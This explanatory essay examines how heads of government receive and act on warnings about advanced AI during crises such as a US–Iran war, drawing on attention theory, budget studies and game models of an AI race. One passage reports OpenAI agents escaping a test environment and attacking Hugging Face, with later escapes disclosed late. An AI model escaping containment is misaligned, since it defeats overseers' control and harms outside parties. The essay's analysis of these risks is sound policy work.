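# How heads of government respond to warnings about advanced AI during other crises

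## How warnings about advanced AI reach heads of government

Since 2023, scientists, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and government institutes have warned presidents and prime ministers that advanced AI could do severe harm or escape human control. A warning here means a message that serious harm may come, sent early enough for the recipient to act on it. A head of government is the person who leads a state's executive, which includes some presidents and China's top leader. Most of these warnings leave the timing and scale of the harm uncertain, and they go to leaders who are also dealing with wars, energy prices and trade disputes.

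In Washington on Tuesday 7 April 2026, senior officials were responding to a warning about advanced AI while the president was dealing with a war. The AI company Anthropic announced Mythos that day, a model that the company says can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at short notice, to make sure they were preparing for attacks with such models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell traced the meeting to talks that Anthropic had already held with US officials. President Donald Trump was in the sixth week of a war with Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Ceasefire Has Been Extended. So Has the Hormuz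 Standoff* (2026) recounts that he threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" in the hours before that evening's ceasefire.

Bloomberg did not report whether anyone had briefed Trump about Mythos. By Friday his economic adviser Kevin Hassett was telling Fox News that there was "definitely a sense of urgency", so the warning had reached White House staff by then. The same officials also had to deal with both the war and the warning. In March, according to LiFO's *Η στιγμή που διακόπτεται συνέντευξη του Αμερικανού υπουργού Οικονομικών*, a Greek news report, an aide stopped an interview with Bessent after thirteen minutes because the president wanted him at once. Bessent came back about two hours later and talked about Iran.

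### What the warnings are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but it broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol in September 2025. One speaker there took AGI to mean cognitive labour limited only by computing power, and another took it to mean a system that could "automate the process of automation". A minister who hears the first definition will think of jobs, while the second gives a minister reason to watch what happens inside AI laboratories.

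Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase may refer to ordinary technology policy in an American document. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The participants at the Capitol expected it to appear more as a lasting pattern of behaviour that is hard to detect, interrupt or reverse than as a single malfunction.

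Different officials handle each of the harms that recur in the warnings. Cyberattack is the most immediate. In Washington, the Treasury and the central bank dealt with it in April. In London, the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister told business leaders that new models could do work that once took rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Health, biodefence and intelligence agencies handle warnings about biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could guide a non-expert through work that used to need long technical training. Defence and foreign ministries handle the risk of military miscalculation, in which AI shortens the time for a decision or a government misjudges how far ahead its rival is.

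No government department has traditionally handled the risk of losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that risks might come from malicious people who misuse models and also "from the models themselves". Police forces and spy agencies know how to pursue malicious people. For risks from the models, Britain relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which tests frontier AI and advises ministers. Participants at the Capitol meeting called the American effort fragmented, and the Federation of American Scientists suggested a single hub like the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools terrorism intelligence from many agencies.

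### The channels, their filters and their messengers

An intelligence warning begins with analysts, who turn reports and test results into an assessment. If senior officials decide it merits the leader's time, a briefer presents it alongside other threats. American agencies have direct evidence because developers voluntarily let them screen frontier models before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The director of national intelligence has a second route to the president through the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force the director leads jointly with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign adversaries, so their briefings probably suit news of a Chinese laboratory's progress better than news of an American model misbehaving.

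Other warnings come up through the departments. In the United States, a department's paper goes to the National Security Council staff, then to a meeting of deputies, and then to the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares recommendations for the president. Anyone along the way can soften the paper, merge it with another or hold it until more urgent business is finished. The staff have no particular stake in AI. They want a text that every department can sign and an agenda that fits the time available, which disadvantages a warning that no department is responsible for.

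A science adviser can skip most of those steps. When the UK government published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, so one person could take a test result from the laboratory to Downing Street. This dual role reduces independence, because the adviser who should judge the institute's findings also helps to produce them. Advisers also have their own careers to consider. In a 2026 UK Parliament committee letter, the writer was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role.

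AISI can test models, unlike most messengers inside a government, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. But the companies control access. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader then raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Such an institute gains budget and standing when it describes greater danger, but it also has reason to be tactful because it needs the companies' cooperation.

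Company heads can bypass officials and speak directly to heads of government. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November 2026, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Such people know more about unreleased models than anyone in government, but they also have a commercial interest in them. Sceptics cited by TVW suspect that talk of doom could lead to rules that favour large companies over smaller competitors. Company heads can also reach a president without having a warning to give. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, put Trump on speaker before a Los Angeles technology summit in mid-September, and that Trump used the call to dismiss AI safety.

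A public warning, such as an open letter, reaches a leader only if somebody raises it with them, which can happen within hours. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew 153 million views in 36 hours, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. His colleague Evan Hubinger then wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and on the same Wednesday Burnham faced questions about AI's dangers in the House of Commons. It is harder to judge what such messengers stand to gain. Coxon gave up his job and denied that his post was a marketing stunt, but the former minister Darren Jones noted that some people attributed the alarm to hype ahead of a stock market listing.

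Summits are the slowest route. National officials negotiate the agenda and most of the text in advance, and the host has the most say over what comes first. The G7 and the UN Security Council both took up AI in 2026. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But he conceded that the world could not wait for that November's summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

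### Five stages of response

To respond fully to a warning, a leader must receive it, believe it, give it priority, decide to act and follow through. Priority depends on attention, meaning the leader's time and staff effort, and a leader can agree with a warning without giving it any. Failures at different stages can look very similar from outside because little happens in each case.

Companies can stop a warning at the first stage by keeping quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. International Business Times UK reported that OpenAI and other firms later disclosed further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Leaders could not act on these escapes in the meantime.

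Trump's remarks to the Los Angeles summit are an example of disbelief. He said of the fear that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax," but conceded in the same call that "we have to be careful".

Britain's promised AI law seems to have stalled because other matters took priority. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, the government had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed the delay on "competing priorities", though its writer, a Labour supporter of the law, had reason to choose a kind explanation.

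The Super Intelligence Force has not yet decided on binding rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in October 2026 with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents. In November its members discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, but did not say whether any new rules would follow. The deadline falls in February 2027, so the force may still decide on binding rules.

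The voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies could still fail if the companies don't follow through. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to "aim to" have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. If the dates pass without auditors or reviews, the warning will have passed through four stages but changed little.

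A speech is weak evidence of how far a leader has gone in responding to a warning about advanced AI. It shows that the warning arrived and that the leader wants the public to think it was believed, but it takes only an hour or so. Budgets, laws and standing committees are stronger evidence because they require more of a government. A budget takes money from other uses. A law uses scarce parliamentary time and stays in force until someone repeals it. A standing committee commits the leader's future hours and gives officials a regular place to bring bad news.

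10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four parts of Burnham's announcements of 30 November 2026, which followed a letter from AISI: a warning to members of Parliament, a Cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham himself, a cyber security bill and £500 million in the Budget. The money has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, as well as tests of frontier AI. The bill concerns the security of essential services and their suppliers, and would not govern how companies train frontier models. Of the four, the committee is probably the best sign that the prime minister will keep spending time on AI.

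Speeches can also make a response look smaller than it is. Trump called the danger a hoax, then announced his task force about three weeks later. Even so, AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

### Public warnings and competing crises, 2023 to 2026

Public warnings became more specific between 2023 and 2026. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a date or mechanism. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, the second edition of a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assembled the scientific evidence for governments. In July 2026 employees of AI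 companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet.

The conflict with Iran was the largest of the competing crises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) gives dates for most of its turning points, and the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes how the June deal broke down. Nearly a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so the fighting became a problem for finance ministries and central banks too. Egan's *US-Iran agreement takes the heat off Kevin Warsh* (2026) explains that the jump in fuel prices meant the Federal Reserve might have to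 fight inflation and unemployment at once.

| Date | Warning about AI | Competing crisis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | War in Ukraine, in its second year |
| April 2025 | | China holds military exercises around Taiwan (1–2 April); Trump announces tariffs on most trading partners (2 April) |
| June 2025 | | Israel attacks Iran (13 June); the United States bombs three nuclear sites (21 June); Trump announces a ceasefire (23 June) |
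| October 2025 | | Trump and Xi Jinping agree a trade truce in South Korea (30 October) |
| December 2025 | | Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 AI chips to China (8 December); China again holds exercises around Taiwan (29–30 December) |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | The United States and Israel attack Iran (28 February); Iran then largely closes the Strait of Hormuz |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos; Bessent and Powell warn the banks (7 April) | Ceasefire with Iran (7 April) |
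| June 2026 | | Interim deal with Iran (14 June), which breaks down about two weeks later |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | The United States pauses a renewed campaign against Iran (late July) |
| September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | The United States destroys five Iranian oil tankers and Brent crude passes $100 a barrel (by 11 September) |
| November 2026 | AISI's letter to Burnham | Burnham travels to Berlin for a meeting of Ukraine's backers (18 November) |

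Warnings about advanced AI coincided with other crises, but the timing alone does not show that the crises drew leaders' attention away from the warnings. Leaders may have too little time and staff to deal with an uncertain harm while more immediate ones need decisions. They may instead hear the warnings, and perhaps even believe them, but hold back because a rival state could gain from their caution. Leaders may also be right to discount the warnings, because the evidence is uncertain and some of the people giving them stand to gain a lot.

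## The view that leaders have too little attention to give

On this view, heads of government neglect warnings about advanced AI mainly because they lack time, a limit that affects how governments handle every issue. Political scientists have spent decades studying how governments choose which problems to work on, mostly through subjects such as crime, farm payments and nuclear power. Almost none of that work is about AI, but it is the best support for this view.

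### Attention as the scarce resource

This view builds on the work of Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". As Jonaityte and Warglien note in *Attention and Organizations*, he concluded that organisations need to ration attention among the sources that might consume it. Sending a prime minister another report may therefore not help, because someone has to read it, which leaves less time for everything else.

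The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner turned this idea into a theory of government. Their book *The Politics of Attention* (2005) starts from the observation that policymakers usually have too much information. Agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics press it on them without being asked, and the hard part is deciding which problems can wait.

A large government can put off that decision by dividing the work. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing, and departments can run old policies for decades without anyone at the top reviewing them. Simon called this parallel processing. But decisions that are new or involve several departments go to leaders, who can take up only a few matters at a time.

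Policy therefore tends to stay still and then jump. While no senior person is looking at an issue, the existing rules and budgets continue, even as they become less suited to the world. When the issue reaches leaders, they may have to correct years of error at once. They may also start to see it differently. American officials in the 1950s thought of nuclear power as progress, but by the 1960s it had become a matter of environmental danger, workplace safety and the spread of nuclear weapons.

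Jones and Baumgartner add that an issue has to pass some threshold before leaders act on it, and that the threshold moves. A warning about AI that would lead to action in a quiet month may lead to nothing when other crises fill the agenda, even if the warning is just as strong and the leader is just as willing to believe it.

### What the budget figures show

Jones and Baumgartner tested the theory using the spending that the US Congress had authorised over about fifty years after the Second World War. They sorted it into some 60 categories and adjusted it for inflation. They then calculated each category's percentage change from one year to the next and put all the changes into a single chart.

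The chart had a tall, narrow peak, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than a bell curve has. If officials had adjusted spending in proportion to the news they received, it should have looked like a bell curve. The typical category grew by a little over 4% a year, but 75 of the annual changes were increases of more than 130%, and cuts of a quarter were not that unusual. Other researchers found the same shape in Britain's national budget, Danish local budgets and the budgets of Texas school districts.

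Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared budgets across many Western democracies in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) urged caution about claims that budget changes follow one exact mathematical law, but the general pattern of long periods of little change and sudden jumps seems solid.

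It is less clear that scarce attention causes the pattern. Many people must agree to a budget, and any of them can delay it, which alone could produce long periods of little change followed by a jump. Jones and Baumgartner accept this and include it in their theory as "institutional friction". *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) tries to divide the large budget changes among several possible causes, which would hardly be necessary if attention explained them all. Budgets are also, at best, indirect evidence of how a president spends time.

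The figures are also evidence that outside events alone don't determine which issues a leader takes up. US federal spending on crime and justice was flat in the 1970s, when crime was rising, and grew in the 1980s and 1990s, when crime was falling. Defence spending rose sharply under Ronald Reagan, who wanted the build-up and argued for it, although Jones and Baumgartner judge that the Soviet threat had not increased. A leader who cares enough about an issue can apparently find time for it, which weakens the excuse that there was no time for AI.

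Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge another limit. They compare themselves to meteorologists, who understand how a warm spot in the Atlantic grows into a hurricane but can't predict which warm spot will. Their theory describes a pattern across many budget decisions, so it is little help in predicting when a particular issue, such as AI, will reach a particular president.

### Windows, shocks and noise

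In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that three things in government usually move separately: the problems officials worry about, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as a new administration or a swing in public mood. Occasionally they line up and a "policy window" opens briefly, allowing someone who already has a proposal to push it through. On this account, a warning about AI could fail simply because nobody had a workable bill ready during the few weeks when ministers were interested.

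A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda, can open a policy window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) draw on his work in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that such shocks create urgency and change what leaders expect to lose by not acting, until attention fades or a new crisis takes over. For example, Jones and Baumgartner show that US federal spending on energy rose sharply after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and later dropped to a fraction of that level.

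AI campaigners already describe leaders' attention as scarce. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model "cracked open a brief window of attention". The writer, who runs a think tank and admits to having a stake in the matter, also complains that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks, so by this account attention was only part of what was missing.

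The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that a busy government can also miss a warning because the true signals are mixed in with many others that point elsewhere or mean nothing, which she called noise. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, whose codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Commanders in Hawaii were worried about sabotage, and officials in Washington expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia. It was obvious only afterwards which messages had mattered. A head of government in 2026 hears about AI from people who predict mass unemployment, an economic boom, a Chinese lead or human extinction, and has no simple way to tell which of them is right.

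Wohlstetter's account can make the recipients look more or less excusable than they were, depending on how much hindsight influences the reader. In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) addressed that problem by treating a warning as an attempt to persuade someone. They examined how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. One chapter covers hindsight bias about the Rwandan genocide, including the risk that researchers misidentify what counted as a warning at the time.

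Their conclusion only partly supports the attention view. They reject the usual complaint that leaders were unreceptive or lacked political will, which helps the case that leaders are overloaded rather than stubborn. But the factors they cite instead are the nature of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person who warns and the person who listens. Two warnings that reach the same minister in the same busy week could therefore fare quite differently. An overloaded minister may rely on trusted people because there isn't time to check everything, and so use trust to decide which warnings to consider. Still, a warning about AI may fail because of who delivers it, in which case giving the minister more time wouldn't have helped.

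### An illustration with a priority score

A hypothetical example shows how a rising threshold can delay an issue. Suppose that officials give each issue a priority score, and that AI starts at 20. Its score grows by 10% a quarter as evidence builds up, so after *n* quarters it is 20 × 1.1ⁿ. If an issue needs a score of 40 to reach the leader, AI gets there after eight quarters, at about 43. If a war raises the threshold to 60, AI gets there after twelve quarters, at about 63. The war delays AI by a year without changing anyone's view of it.

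The delay depends on how fast concern grows. At 5% a quarter, AI would need 15 quarters to reach the lower bar and 23 to reach the higher one, so the same war would delay action by two years. A crowded agenda delays slow-building dangers most. A visible AI disaster that added 40 points at the start would bring the issue to either bar at once, which is why people who hold this view give so much attention to focusing events.

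No government keeps such a score, and a real one would not grow smoothly. The illustration also assumes that the war does not affect how much anyone worries about AI, which may well be wrong.

### Do leaders need a crisis before they act?

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the White House, arguing that national security leaders "rarely get to choose what to care about". George W. Bush planned to reduce America's global commitments until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Moscow so he could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events in advance but had mostly not planned for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd expect AI to disrupt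 leaders' plans even more, perhaps within the current presidential term, and want Washington to prepare now.

Their three examples are all shocks that did change a president's priorities. To know how often this happens, one would also need to look at the shocks that presidents largely ignored and the plans they kept despite them. Even in the three examples, the leaders still had a good deal of choice. September 11 forced Bush to deal with terrorism, but it did not force him to invade Iraq, which Jones and Baumgartner treat as an over-reaction to ambiguous signals.

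Wilkinson and colleagues go further and argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. They say crises leave less time for decisions and weaken the people who would normally block them. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments agreed to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold, and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

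Wilkinson and colleagues blame the failure of international governance on rivalry, weak institutions and the power of private companies, not on lack of foresight. Their paper often sounds like a case for the attention view, and they call AI "a peripheral concern to decision-makers". But they expect that to change within about two years, and they see no such change coming in the deadlock between the United States and China. If they are right, leaders could give AI much more of their time and still agree on very little.

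Their account of COVID-19 supports the same conclusion. Few subjects, if any, have taken up more of leaders' time in so many countries at once, yet governments responded separately. Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. The financial crisis, by contrast, threatened all the major economies in the same way, and the central banks, finance ministries and G20 already existed to deal with it. Leaders gave both crises their attention, so the difference lay in shared interests and working institutions.

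### Delegation, related crises and late responses

A leader who is busy with a war can leave AI to someone else. Bessent and Powell summoned the bank chiefs over Mythos on the day of the Iran ceasefire, whether or not anyone had briefed Trump. If governments normally work this way, a leader's lack of time should matter much less than the attention view implies.

Jones and Baumgartner reply that delegation delays the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. Leaders have to supervise the people they delegate to, and specialised units may not fit a new problem that needs several of them to work together. The reply is convincing, but it narrows the view. The view now predicts that leaders' governments will respond, even in the middle of a war, to AI warnings about harms that a department already handles, such as cyberattacks on banks, but will put off warnings about loss of control, which no department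 handles. The April meeting fits the first part of that prediction, although one meeting is weak evidence.

A crisis can also draw leaders' attention to a related issue. Albert Einstein's letter about a possible uranium bomb reached Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939, when the war in Europe had given him a reason to care about it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that British policymakers treated COVID-19 as a security threat and so gained resources they could not otherwise have used. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (2024) allows that American legislators' attention to one set of conflicts might either mark those conflicts as the legitimate ones or spread to other issues.

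In the illustration, if a war raised the bar from 40 to 60 but also raised AI's starting score from 20 to 30, AI would still get through after eight quarters, as in peacetime. A defender of the attention view can accept this and say that the kind of crisis matters. A war fought partly with AI or cyberattacks could help a warning about AI, while a dispute over steel tariffs would only use up time. That seems right, but it means that nobody can work out how far AI slipped in a given year just by counting the crises.

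Leaders may still respond badly once a disaster has their attention, and Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Poorer countries had little say in the banking rules that followed the financial crisis but had to live with them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers within a day and demanded payment, cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack produced little new international governance because no institution was responsible for it. Some of the harms in the AI warnings, especially loss of control, might leave governments with no second chance to respond.

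Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments should prepare beforehand. They recommend draft treaties with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, emergency powers with triggers set in advance, and formal crisis roles for bodies such as AISI. Their own cases support this, since crises mostly strengthened institutions that already existed. But formal roles and emergency powers need money and legislation, and ministers have to find time for both before any disaster has made AI urgent. If attention is as scarce as this view holds, many governments will not be ready when such a disaster happens.

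### What would count against the view

If the threshold for a leader's attention can move, the theory can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because a researcher can infer the threshold from whether the leader acted on AI. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher has to measure how crowded the agenda was separately from what happened to AI, for instance by counting the leader's meetings, summit agenda items or the staff moved to other work. Postponed meetings and papers left unread during a war would be good evidence for the view. A minister's later claim to have been too busy would be weaker evidence, because being busy is a more comfortable excuse than disbelief or fear of a rival.

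The view would be hard to defend if leaders did no more about AI in calm months than during wars, if they took their largest steps at the height of a crisis, or if they spent many hours on AI and still declined to act. Burnham now chairs a Cabinet committee on AI, so if Britain ends up with no rules for the most powerful models, a shortage of his time will be a poor explanation. A crowded agenda should also hold back work on other slow-building dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, about as much as work on AI. If leaders keep working on those through a war and drop only AI, they must have some other reason.

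## The view that leaders hear the warnings but rivalry decides

A leader may believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and still refuse to slow it down, for fear that a rival state would carry on and gain a decisive lead. If so, giving leaders more time to think about AI would change little. In a 1993 essay, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which quotes the essay, reports that the fear of losing America's technological lead to China shapes Washington's approach to AI more than any other belief.

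### Three versions of the argument

Some people argue that restraint is useless unless it is mutual. David Sacks, Trump's AI "czar", said in February 2025 that if America hobbled itself with unnecessary regulations, China would take advantage and win. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

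Xi Jinping's public position is the nearest Chinese equivalent. In September 2026 he said that the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, shared a responsibility to keep the technology "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. But both presidents resisted calls to slow development, as ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports.

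Another worry is that the rival would cheat undetected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." Within the Trump administration in 2026, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter limits on Chinese access to American chips, because intermediaries in Southeast Asia had helped Chinese firms get around the existing ones. Beijing distrusts Washington too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), it regards the chip limits as an attempt to contain China's rise. Chinese officials might well see an American proposal for AI limits the same way.

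The strongest version of this view is that leading is itself the safest course. Trump's July 2025 AI policy called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, and in September 2026 he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, also wants America to win but sees no point in winning without safety. Even Amodei, who in 2026 asked the industry to slow down, argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

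China's government says publicly that it wants specialised AI for industry rather than an all-powerful superintelligence. This is weak evidence of what Xi believes, because a country that is behind in the AI race has good reason to play it down.

These arguments call for different remedies. A leader who objects only to stopping alone could sign a mutual agreement. One who expects cheating would also need inspections. A leader who thinks safety comes from being ahead would refuse even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

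### A two-player racing game

A simple game shows when believing a warning should change a leader's choice. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Racing also risks a catastrophe, in which each state loses 100. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do.

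A state that races alone therefore expects 10 − 100 × p1, and the state it leaves behind expects −10 − 100 × p1. If both race, each expects −100 × p2.

| p1 and p2 | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 | 0 |
| 15% and 20% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −10 − 15 = −25 | −20 | 0 |
| 15% and 30% | 10 − 15 = −5 | −10 − 15 = −25 | −30 | 0 |

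At 5% and 10%, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, scoring 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back and −10 instead of −15 if its rival races. So both race and get −10, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

At 15% and 20%, each state does best by copying the other. If the rival holds back, holding back scores 0 and racing scores −5. If the rival races, racing scores −20 and holding back scores −25. Each state would like to stop, but only if the other does too.

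At 15% and 30%, holding back is best whatever the rival does. It yields 0 against a cautious rival and −25 against a reckless one, compared with −5 and −30 for racing.

In general, a leader who expects the rival to hold back should do the same if p1, the risk when only one side races, is above 10%. If the leader expects the rival to race, they should hold back only if joining in would add more than 10 percentage points to the risk. Even a frightening warning may therefore not change the decision. For example, if the risk is 40% when one side races and 45% when both do, a leader who expects the rival to race still does slightly better by racing (−45) than by holding back (−50).

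In the middle case, the decision depends on how much the leader trusts the rival. With risks of 15% and 20%, a leader should hold back only if the rival is more than 50% likely to do so too. That threshold rises to about 83% with risks of 11% and 16%, and falls to about 33% with risks of 20% and 25%. So a leader who believes the warning more strongly can hold back despite some distrust, and inspections can make up for weaker belief.

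The two leaders may also disagree about the figures. Suppose one accepts 15% and 20% while the other thinks the true figures are 5% and 10%. The doubter will race in any case, and the believer, knowing this, will race too. A warning that convinces only one leader may therefore change nothing, even if that leader is sincere.

### What more detailed models add

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the losses and gains above are invented. More detailed models also find that danger can turn a race into mutual restraint. Roussel and colleagues compare a frontrunner with a laggard, and assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Their payoff formula can be applied to a case where the rivals are level, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. It implies that a state should join its rival in pausing if it thinks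 losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. To pause while the rival races, it would have to think losing control about 8.9 times as bad. Between those two figures, a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

Their model also has an outcome that the simple game lacks, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players did turn to riskier development when they fell behind.

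Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls and the new government safety institutes. This argument is less convincing, because a government can found an institute without being ready to give up a race, and two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants the prohibition.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that rival states both cut safety to the minimum. It measures a state's security by its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper plausibly argues that the danger of domination feels immediate while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. But its security formula has no term for a catastrophe, so in its model restraint could never be worthwhile, even for a leader who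 believed the warnings.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an assumption behind the case for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a superpower. If so, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, as in the middle case above. However, they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a leader who puts it at 5% could accept their account of the stakes and still want to race.

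In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, and when it is high, only restraint can. But in their stable form of restraint, the leading company stops until the other catches up. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States was ahead "by quite a bit". Restraint of this kind would require him to let China catch up, which would be hard for a president who has promised to win.

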